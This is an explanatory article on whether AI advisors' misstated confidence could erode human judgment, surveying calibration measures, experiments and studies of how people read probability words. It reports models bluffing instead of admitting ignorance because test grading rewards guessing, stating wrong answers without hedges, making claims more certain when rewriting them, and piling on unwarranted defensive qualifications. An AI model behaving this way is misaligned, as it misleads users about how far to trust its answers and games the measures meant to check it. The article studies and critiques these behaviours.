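# Can Overconfident AI Advisors Erode Human Judgment Across a Population?

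## Calibration, probability words and the question

AI systems usually give advice in words, some of which express how likely the advice is to be right. Suppose an AI advisor calls 100 claims "very likely", such as that a lease clause is unenforceable or that a rash is an allergy, and 70 of them prove true. If readers took "very likely" to mean about 85%, they were on average 15 percentage points more confident than the advisor's record justified. They could not have detected this gap from any single answer.

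Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Things that a well-calibrated advisor calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Overconfidence is stated or felt confidence that exceeds accuracy, so the readers in the example are overconfident by 15 points. Underconfidence is the reverse. Both describe a series of judgments, so being wrong about one claim held with 85% confidence doesn't show overconfidence. A well-calibrated person would be wrong on about 15 of every 100 such claims.

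When an advisor expresses confidence in words, the probability it intends can differ from the one readers perceive. The intended probability is the number a speaker or AI system would give for its claim, and the perceived probability is the number a reader takes from the words. The example fixes the perceived probability at 85% but leaves the intended one open, and the right remedy depends on it. If the advisor would have answered "70%" when asked for a figure, its estimates were sound but it chose the wrong phrase. If it would have answered "85%", readers understood the phrase as intended, but the estimate was wrong. If it would have answered "95%", readers had already discounted the advice, but not by enough. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, found that AI systems attach different values to words such as "possible" than people do.

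Wording overstates confidence when readers infer a probability further from 50% than the evidence warrants, and understates it when they infer one closer to 50%. Overstatement can therefore occur with low probabilities too. If an advisor calls a 20% risk "very unlikely" and readers take that to mean 5%, the advisor has overstated its confidence by 15 percentage points.

### Putting a number on the error

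The usual way to score a probability goes back to the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. For a claim that turns out either true or false, the Brier score is

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. A reader who holds all 100 claims at 85% scores (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 on each of the 70 true ones and (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225 on each of the 30 false ones, an average of 0.7 × 0.0225 + 0.3 × 0.7225 = 0.2325. A reader who had held them at 70% would have averaged 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The excess is 0.0225, exactly the square of the 15-point gap.

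That holds generally. If claims of some kind come true at a rate r and a person states p for each of them, the expected score is

(p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The term r(1 − r) measures how uncertain the outcome is and does not depend on p. The term (p − r)² is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero only when p equals r. Nobody can improve an expected Brier score by sounding more or less sure than the record supports. Because the gap is squared, a reader who had taken "very likely" to mean certainty would have had twice the gap but four times the penalty, adding 0.09 to the 0.21.

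The Brier score also depends on how well an advisor separates safer claims from shakier ones. Suppose a better-informed advisor could sort the same 100 claims into 50 that deserve 90% and 50 that deserve 50%. Overall, 70% of the claims would still come true, so this advisor and one who says 70% every time would both be perfectly calibrated. But the better-informed advisor's expected score would be 0.17 instead of 0.21, which is lower and therefore better.

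Research on AI systems more often uses expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after one has sorted answers into bins by confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers given with complete certainty. With N answers in all and n(b) of them in bin b,

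ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

summed over the bins. In the opening example every answer sits in one bin and the ECE is 0.15. The vertical bars mean that ECE has no sign. Imagine a system that states 90% for half its answers and 60% for the other half, and gets 75% of each half right. Its ECE is again 0.15, yet its average confidence equals its accuracy and its overall overconfidence is zero. For a question about whether advisors push people in one direction, a low or high ECE settles little, and Michael and colleagues accordingly report overconfidence, average confidence minus average accuracy, as a separate measure.

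### Accuracy can rise while calibration gets worse

Help can make people right more often without making them better judges of how often they are right. Whenever it raises their confidence more than their accuracy, they become more overconfident, even if their accuracy improves a great deal.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had a ChatGPT window beside each problem and had to prompt it at least once. They averaged 12.98 correct answers, against 9.45 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had worked on the same problems alone. They believed they had solved 16.5, an overestimate of about three and a half problems, or nearly 18 percentage points.

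Some of the overestimate would probably have existed without ChatGPT. When asked how many problems they would have solved without it, participants guessed 11.6, about two more than the unaided group actually solved. By this rough comparison between one group's guess and another's score, ChatGPT accounts for perhaps a problem and a half of the overestimate. Participants also thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 problems, when it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so a good part of their apparent overconfidence in themselves may be overconfidence in the tool.

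A second experiment added the comparison group missing from the first. According to Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, the researchers divided 452 people into an aided and an unaided group and offered a bonus to anyone whose estimate matched their score. The aided group again did better and overestimated its results. Its members were also about as confident on the problems they got wrong as on those they got right. The Brier score captures this failure to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while a simple average does not.

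Other experiments show the same pattern, but less strongly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% once they saw the AI's answer. An explanation of the answer then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, although the changes in confidence were small compared with the earlier gain in accuracy. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports a weaker relationship between confidence and accuracy among people who asked for AI advice. Participants chose whether to ask, so this may reflect differences between the people who asked and those who didn't, rather than an effect of the advice.

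AI help can also reduce overconfidence, so its effect on calibration is not fixed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to AI systems were badly overconfident, but less so than novices without access. When they reported complete certainty, their accuracy averaged about 0.45, compared with roughly 0.35 for those without access.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers a reason why calibration matters even if the answers are better: two people can hand in identical work and differ widely in whether they could find an error in it or do it again without the AI. A person checks the answers she knows are shaky, so if she is equally sure of all of them, she has no reason to check any.

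### A wrong belief, an overconfident person, a changed norm

Talk of AI "eroding judgment" runs together three outcomes that call for different evidence.

The mildest harm is a wrong belief about one question. Suppose an AI advisor tells a tenant that a lease clause is very likely unenforceable. The tenant takes this to mean an 85% chance, when the evidence supports only 70%, and refuses to pay. The error may be expensive, but it is limited to the lease. Researchers can detect this kind of error by comparing what people believe after advice with what the evidence supports on the same question.

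A lasting rise in a person's own overconfidence is different from borrowing an advisor's beliefs. With such a rise, the tenant would be too sure about unrelated things months later, without AI, such as how long a repair will take, who will win an election, or whether she has remembered a date correctly. However many beliefs people borrow from an advisor, establishing this effect requires testing them on new questions, without help, and comparing them with similar people who never had the advice.

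A calibration norm is a community's shared expectation of how sure someone should be before using a given word or number. Examples include what a doctor must know before writing "almost certainly" and how often a forecaster's "likely" may be wrong before colleagues complain. If everyone came to use and understand "very likely" as 70%, the phrase in the opening example would no longer mislead readers, and each individual might be perfectly calibrated. But people would misread older documents and would need a new phrase for 85%. Evidence of such a change has to come from usage and interpretation across many speakers over time.

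A population could become overconfident in its beliefs, get worse at unaided judgment or change how it uses probability words, and none of these implies another. For example, people could hold millions of slightly overconfident beliefs about leases and rashes while their unaided judgment and their use of probability words stayed the same.

### The links between one answer and a population

For an advisor's errors of confidence to become a lasting fault in the judgment of a population, six things have to be true together.

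1. AI systems misstate confidence in a consistent direction. The 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but they were underconfident on easy tests, so the direction depends on what people ask.
2. People hear the misstatement. If readers routinely took "very likely" from an AI as 70%, the overstatement in the opening example would end at the page.
3. Their judgments move. Someone who reads the advice, understands it and keeps her own estimate is unharmed.
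4. The movement outlasts the advice and reaches questions on which the person had no help.
5. Correction is weak. People who see how the advice turns out might learn to discount it, and in the experiment of *Learning to Trust* (2026) participants did get better at reading an AI's confidence signals, even distorted ones.
6. The same few systems move many people the same way. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel in an average, and errors in a common direction do not.

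A wrong belief about a single question needs only the first three steps, so it is the easiest harm to demonstrate and the least informative about the others. Lasting harms need more steps, and the effect can shrink at each one. In an invented but plausible example, a person who starts at a correct 70% hears 85%, moves 40% of the way and ends at 76%. If a quarter of that 6-point shift carried over into her unaided judgment, she would be 1.5 points more overconfident than before. That is a small change, but someone who consults an assistant every day is pushed hundreds of times a year, and we would need measurements to know whether the pushes add up, level off or fade.

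Overconfidence is harder to correct than it may seem because one person sees few outcomes. Suppose the tenant learns the outcomes of only ten claims, and seven prove true. An advisor whose "85%" was entirely accurate would do that badly or worse about 18% of the time, so her results are only weak evidence of overconfidence. Seventy successes in 100 claims would be strong evidence, but few people keep such a tally, and for many kinds of advice the truth never comes out.

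Understatement acts through the same six links, but in the opposite direction. If the advisor had called its 100 claims "possible" and readers had taken that to mean 55%, their Brier score would have been 0.2325, the same as if they had assumed 85%. Heavy hedging on solid facts can increase the error far more. If claims of a certain kind are true 97% of the time, but the advisor says "may" and the reader assumes 60%, the excess Brier score is 0.1369, six times that in the opening example. Miscalibration harms the patient who dismisses a well-founded warning as much as the tenant who trusts a weak claim.

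A shift toward more or less confidence can either improve or worsen calibration. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in themselves drifts toward the confidence an AI displays, and that the effect on calibration depends on their initial confidence, their accuracy and the AI's displayed confidence. If someone is right 65% of the time but 75% sure, an AI displaying 85% confidence that draws her halfway toward its level leaves her 80% sure, and her overconfidence grows from 10 points to 15. With the same halfway shift, an AI displaying 65% would cut it to 5. Most participants in that experiment were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward its level would worsen their calibration.

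Such a push could reach many people. OpenAI told a press briefing that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed on December 3, 2026 by DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The best figures on what people want from these systems come from the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49% use AI chatbots, about half of them daily. Of these users, 86% search for information with them (42% of all adults), 42% get medical advice (20% of all adults) and 20% look for emotional support or advice (10% of all adults).

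Chatbot use is concentrated in a few products. In the same survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 24% used Gemini, Google's assistant, while no other chatbot passed 17%. In addition, 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least one adult in ten reads AI-written answers without using a chatbot.

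## How AI systems put their confidence into words

The first link in the chain requires AI systems to misstate their confidence in a consistent direction, so it matters how researchers measure that confidence. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Researchers can look up the probability a model gives its answer or, where a company doesn't disclose it, ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or study how it words its answers when nobody has asked about confidence. This wording is usually all that a user sees.

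These readings often differ, so an AI system's intended probability depends partly on how one asks for it. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. Each model gave a confidence along with its answer, rated the answer again in a separate call, and then answered the question three more times. DeepSeek was right 91% of the time but rated its answers at only 78% on average in the separate call. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight, all three extra answers repeated the mistake, so their agreement wrongly suggested high confidence. Rewording the request for a rating changed the rating by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, although the answer stayed the same.

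For GPT-4o and two Llama models, Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to be higher than the stated numbers and slightly worse calibrated, so the stated number is not simply an inflated report of a more modest internal estimate. Part of this difference is an artifact, because a model that has just concluded in its reasoning that "the answer should be C" will then write "C" with near certainty.

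The confidence numbers models give on request seem to separate right answers from wrong ones much better than the words they choose unprompted. A standard measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The numbers that Meyer and colleagues collected along with the answers scored 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found a score of 0.56 for unprompted wording. The models and questions differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

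Sadi and colleagues asked five open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) 142 factual questions without mentioning confidence. Overall, 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Only 2% of wrong answers contained boosters such as "definitely". The models mostly overstated their confidence by leaving out hedges, stating wrong answers as plainly as right ones. Hedges were somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%, but the models used them too rarely to help much.

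The researchers also removed an essential detail from each question, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail, or declined to answer, about a third of the time. They answered the rest and got 52% of those answers wrong. They hedged these wrong answers hardly more often than their wrong answers to the complete questions, and only 6% of the answers mentioned an assumption or a missing detail. However, the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging, and the two raters agreed only moderately on what counted as a hedge until they reread the definitions and scored the answers again.

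Commercial chatbots can give wrong answers without expressing doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Ulmer and colleagues also analyzed five commercial models themselves and found that hedges and boosters (expressions of certainty) matched correctness perfectly in some cases and were inversely related to it in others.

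### How large the errors are

Michael and colleagues measured the average overconfidence of nine points across eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3. The tests covered trivia, school science, reading comprehension, law-school logic puzzles and the detection of fabricated answers. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they averaged 59% accuracy, and on detecting fabricated answers. On the science and reading questions, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

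A sixth test isolated the effect of difficulty. Each model guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, then stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from US life tables. The models' average confidence was 34% for the one-year range, where the true probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%. Their confidence rose as the range widened, but by much less than the true probability did. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have long documented it in people.

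Overconfidence also differs greatly between models. On the life-expectancy test the reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the chat models averaged 66.5% and 52.8%.

Newer models differ even in whether they are overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about mathematics, spatial reasoning, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103, and Claude was underconfident in all four categories. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model from the same generation, scored 0.367. Picking answers at random and stating 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875,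 and five of the 15 models did worse than that. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) gives figures for more recent models. In one test, the models read values off images of charts and tables, which was easy for most of them.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Gap (points) |
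|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | +13.5 |

Four of the six models were underconfident, and one model's confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. Gemini was the least accurate and had nearly the highest confidence. Sánchez also gave six models harder questions that required combining facts from several financial documents. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 89% when the models had only the relevant documents and from 68% to 81% when they had irrelevant ones too. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence on these tasks whether they were right or wrong, but several of the audit's conclusions depend on an automatic grader with known flaws.

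### Why training raises confidence

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. To predict well, it must assign probabilities that match how often things occur in the text, so the resulting base model tends to be well calibrated. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions and give answers that people like.

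Language models lose much of their calibration during post-training. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open-weight models before and after post-training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. All six became more accurate but worse calibrated. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, while the expected calibration error (ECE) grew from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase in ECE came from post-training itself, and a smaller part came from the chat format, which labels each passage as the user's or the assistant's.

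One likely reason is the preferences of the people who rate answers during post-training. Developers often ask raters which of two answers they prefer, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, and then adjust the chatbot to score higher with the reward model. Raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and reward models learn the same preference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models favored confident responses whether or not they were correct. Their own comparison, however, treats post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much of the damage came from raters' preferences.

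Test grading gives models a separate incentive to bluff. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the fact that some errors are unavoidable after pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen one only once, or never, can't work it out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to invent answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. This lack of knowledge doesn't explain why models bluff instead of admitting they don't know. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

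Their explanation for the bluffing is arithmetic. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then earns p on average and an admission of ignorance earns 0, so guessing pays at 5% just as it does at 95%. If a wrong answer cost three points, a guess would earn

p − 3(1 − p)

which is positive only when p exceeds 75%. Under the usual rule, a model that never admits doubt will outscore an otherwise identical model that does, and developers compete on these scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight of the most cited tests, among them GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

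The argument is sound, but it only concerns whether a model answers at all. A model could guess every time and still say "this is only a guess", and a test that grades only the answer would not lower its score for saying so. Developers can also train against the incentive. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested asked for a missing detail a third of the time, although the usual grading doesn't reward this.

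Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues identified another cause, which they call ownership bias. They gave models a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident the models were that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had given it, or in the user's turn. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn. The difference averaged 18 percentage points when the models gave percentages and 27 when they chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to equally spaced numbers. (The paper's abstract gives the largest difference as 26%.) With phrases, the difference for individual models ranged from under 3 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, showed differences of 11 points with percentages and 22 with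 phrases.

The researchers presented each question's four options, one at a time, as the model's own answer, including ones it would never have chosen. Since only one option can be right, the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared in the assistant's turn, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. The better-known tendency of chatbots to agree with their users would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers.

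### Certainty in rewritten text

People also use AI systems to summarize, simplify and rephrase what others have written, and the new version may not preserve the author's level of confidence. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a sentence from a chest X-ray report that gave lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. A small AI model, asked to paraphrase the sentence, gave the disease as the cause.

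They define the change formally. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the change from an original to its rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

and the certainty distortion of a set of texts is the share of them for which δ is not zero. They count increases and decreases separately. Because nobody can measure c directly, they had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge which of two texts conveyed the main finding with more certainty. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, and a pair counted as changed only if both judgments pointed the same way.

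The material consisted of 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge or similar marker. Five mostly small and cheap models (GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) paraphrased each sentence. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as if for the *New York Times* and the medical ones in plain language for patients.

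Between 12.5% and 75% of the rewrites changed the certainty of the original, depending on the model and the task. Rewriting as news changed it most often, and simplifying for patients least often. Most models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. However, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often on the scientific sentences, and Llama weakened the medical ones more often than it strengthened them. Journalistic conventions explain only part of the effect. By the same measure, human-written news sentences about the same findings changed certainty in 24% of cases, compared with 44% to 75% for the models, although the human writers may have had more context.

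Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse for medical text. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased X-ray sentences once, 20% became more certain than the original. After five successive paraphrases, each based on the previous one, 40% were more certain than the original, while the share of weakened sentences hardly changed. For scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase. A finding that passes through an AI summary, an AI-drafted email and an AI search answer might therefore change at each step or mostly at the first.

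Larger models did not remove the problem, and some weakened claims more often than they strengthened them. When rewriting news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of sentences and strengthened 32% of all sentences. The full-size GPT-5.4 changed 46%, strengthening 15% and weakening about twice as many. On medical paraphrases, however, GPT-5.4 mostly strengthened claims. It changed the certainty in 19% of all cases and strengthened it in 16%.

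The measure counts changes in certainty but not their size, so replacing "suggests" with "indicates" counts the same as replacing "may" with "is". People also often disagree about which text sounds more certain. When 129 people compared 240 of the pairs, their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale (Krippendorff's alpha) where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The AI judge's correlation with the group's average opinion was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical member. The results therefore describe an average impression, and many individual readers would not notice a given shift. A more certain rewrite is an overstatement only if the original's level of certainty was about right, which is more plausible for a radiologist's "may" than for every claim in a scientific paper.

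### When AI systems hedge too much

Some recent models add too many qualifications instead. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. They then counted qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported. In passages analyzing results, the original text had 0.04 of these per 100 words, Claude Opus 5.5's revisions had 0.08, and GPT-6-astra's had 1.30. GPT-6-astra also softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%, in sentences of the form "these gains do not by themselves establish that...". Earlier GPT versions, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, added almost no unsupported qualifications.

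The models' caution depended on the request. When asked only for polishing, no model added unsupported qualifications. Asking for scientific accuracy brought most of them back, and asking the models to address a reviewer's likely concerns produced the most. To find out whether the caution was warranted, two doctoral students checked 58 claims against the full papers. Both judged 28 of GPT-6-astra's changes warranted and 10 unnecessary, and every change to a claim that both considered overstated or contradicted was warranted. The added qualifications were warranted less often. Of 60 they examined, mostly from GPT-6-astra, they agreed that 36 gave a careful reader no new information, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong.

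Four readers found GPT-6-astra's hedged, defensive versions harder to read and rated the authors' certainty at 3.4 out of 5, against 4.4 for the polished versions. AI reviewers, however, preferred the defensive versions, and their overall scores fell by 0.8 points out of 10 when the researchers deleted only the qualifications. If developers increasingly train models on other models' judgments, the pressure to sound confident, which came from human raters' preferences, could weaken or even reverse.

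Hedges can also be a matter of style. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays by four AI models with 150 that people had written before ChatGPT. He found that "performed hesitancy" was twice as dense in the AI essays. He uses the term for remarks that call a matter complex or uncertain without pointing to a particular gap in the evidence, so readers can't tell from them which claims to doubt. The prompts invited some of this hesitancy by telling the models to engage honestly with uncertainty.

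### Whether the errors share a direction

The evidence supports the first link, that AI systems overstate confidence, only for some models and uses. AI systems tend to overstate their confidence when they are likely to be wrong, and they tend to strengthen claims when they rewrite them. But many understate their confidence on easy questions, and some of the newest weaken claims when someone asks them to check a text.

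Overconfidence can do harm even if it is limited to hard questions, where answers are most likely to be wrong. For example, an assistant might convey 90% confidence on easy questions, which make up nine in ten, and be right 97% of the time. On the remaining hard questions, it might convey 80% confidence and be right half the time. Its average confidence would be 89% and its average accuracy 92.3%, so it would be slightly underconfident overall. Yet the hard questions would account for two thirds of its excess Brier score (0.0090 of 0.0134).

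A lasting change in a population's judgment would need a steady push over years, and the evidence for that is weaker. Within a few versions, GPT models went from adding almost no unsupported qualifications to adding many, while Claude models given the same request did not. If one company's assistant strengthens claims and another's weakens them, part of the error cancels across their users. The best evidence of a common direction is that models state wrong answers without hedging, but the most careful measurement of this comes from five open-weight models that few people use as their everyday advisor.

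### Attempts to correct the wording

Giving models more careful instructions helps a little. Belem and colleagues told them to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty. Together, these instructions cut the share of distorted news rewrites from 64% to 42%. With the instruction to keep the original certainty, the models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them. This removes the bias on average, but an individual patient can still receive a report that sounds more certain than the original.

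A model can also be trained to put its uncertainty into words. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers from a model to each of several thousand questions and measured how often the other samples were consistent with each answer. They used studies of how people interpret phrases of uncertainty to match each rate to a phrase. An answer consistent with half the other samples got "possible", and one consistent with 85% got "very likely". They then trained the model further on its own answers with these phrases added.

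They scored the match between wording and consistency on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated. Three small open models started at 0.52 or 0.53, so their ordinary wording had almost no relation to how settled their answers were. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores to between 0.55 and 0.59, and the training raised them to between 0.71 and 0.79. For the largest of the three, most of the gain carried over to two other sets of questions, though accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. But the method trains a model to express how consistent its answers are, not how likely they are to be true. A model that repeated the same error in every answer, as DeepSeek sometimes did, would have learned to call that error "certain".

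Ownership bias suggests a remedy that requires no retraining. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the model's answer to it as though the user had written it, then asked for a confidence rating. This lowered the ECE by between 10 and 26 percentage points on average, depending on how they asked for the rating. When a user doesn't ask for a rating, the method can improve the answer only if the company runs the check in the background and rewords the answer accordingly. Longer reasoning may also help. Within the GPT-5 family, ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high one. Kalai and colleagues instead want the most prominent tests to stop penalizing models for admitting uncertainty.

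The leading developers already ask their models to word their confidence honestly. The first version of OpenAI's public rules for model behavior, from May 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" among the defaults, as the blogger thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. It ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. Unlike the usual test grading, that order places no answer above a wrong guess. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was still a statement of intended behavior, and in October 2026 the company reorganized it around five values, one of them honesty and transparency, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic asks its Claude models, in a constitution published in January 2026, to acknowledge uncertainty and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. A Claude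 model that reads charts correctly 97% of the time but states 89% confidence falls short of that standard by understating its confidence.

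## How people turn those words into probabilities

Readers take very different probabilities from the same words, so an overstatement misleads only those who take it to mean a higher probability than the evidence supports. American intelligence officers discovered this variation in 1951, after an official estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-bloc neighbors a "serious possibility". Collins recounts in *How likely is “likely”?* that the CIA analyst Sherman Kent took this to mean a chance of about 65%. When Kent asked members of the Board of National Estimates, which had approved the wording, they gave him figures from 20% to 80%.

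Researchers have since asked thousands of people to put numbers on such phrases, and the averages are much more stable than the individual answers. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compiled average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions the averages differed only modestly between groups. Duan and colleagues later combined several collections into a list of 115 expressions, including these:

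| Phrase | Average reading | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 782 |
| Very likely | 85% | 1,079 |
| Likely | 66% | 2,227 |
| I think it's | 63% | 96 |
| May | 50% | 27 |
| Possible | 46% | 2,663 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 1,752 |
| Very unlikely | 12% | 1,304 |

These figures are rough, because the list mixes direct percentages with midpoints of ranges and rescaled seven-point ratings. They roughly follow a rule that Mosteller and Youtz proposed. Under this rule, adding "very" halves a word's distance from the end of the scale, and adding a negation such as "un-" puts the word at that halved distance from the opposite end. "Likely", at 66%, is 34 points below 100%, so "very likely" should be 17 points below 100% and "unlikely" 17 points above zero. On average, "very likely" is 15 points below 100% and "unlikely" is 20 points above zero.

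People take "unlikely" to be further from 50% than "likely". In the table, "likely" is 16 points above 50% and "unlikely" is 30 points below it. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that positive expressions are usually closer to 50% in meaning than the matching negative ones. An advisor who calls a 70% chance "likely" and a 30% chance "unlikely" may think the two statements are equally strong, but most readers will take the second to be much stronger.

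### How far readers disagree

People's answers vary widely around the averages. Collins' *Words of estimative probability* reports that the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin and his team asked 1,700 people to put numbers on such phrases. For "likely", 90% of the answers fell between 55% and 90%, and for "real possibility", between 20% and 80%. Many answers are still close together in the middle of the range. In the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, half of the answers for "likely" lay between 65% and 75%.

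"Possible" is the least reliable of the common words. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people's interpretations of it ranged from 17% to 89%. Some people seem to use it for anything that isn't ruled out, and others for roughly an even chance, so the average interpretation fits few readers. A single reader can also apply it to a wide range of probabilities. In their 2022 review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel mention physicians for whom "possible" covered a span of 63 percentage points.

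*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018. For 29 of the 35 expressions analyzed, results differed between studies by more than chance would explain. The average probability people assigned ranged from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". The 7% is partly an effect of averaging, because answers can't go below zero and any stray answer pulls the average up. More than half of the studies relied on students and only one asked patients, so these averages may not reflect how people who take medical questions to a chatbot interpret the same words.

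An official definition doesn't determine how the public interprets a phrase. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people assigned probabilities to 19 phrases and compared the phrases in pairs. His *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which British intelligence officials define as a 40% to 50% chance. Participants split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable. Answers differed little by country, with Americans giving figures only about 1.03 times as high as Britons did.

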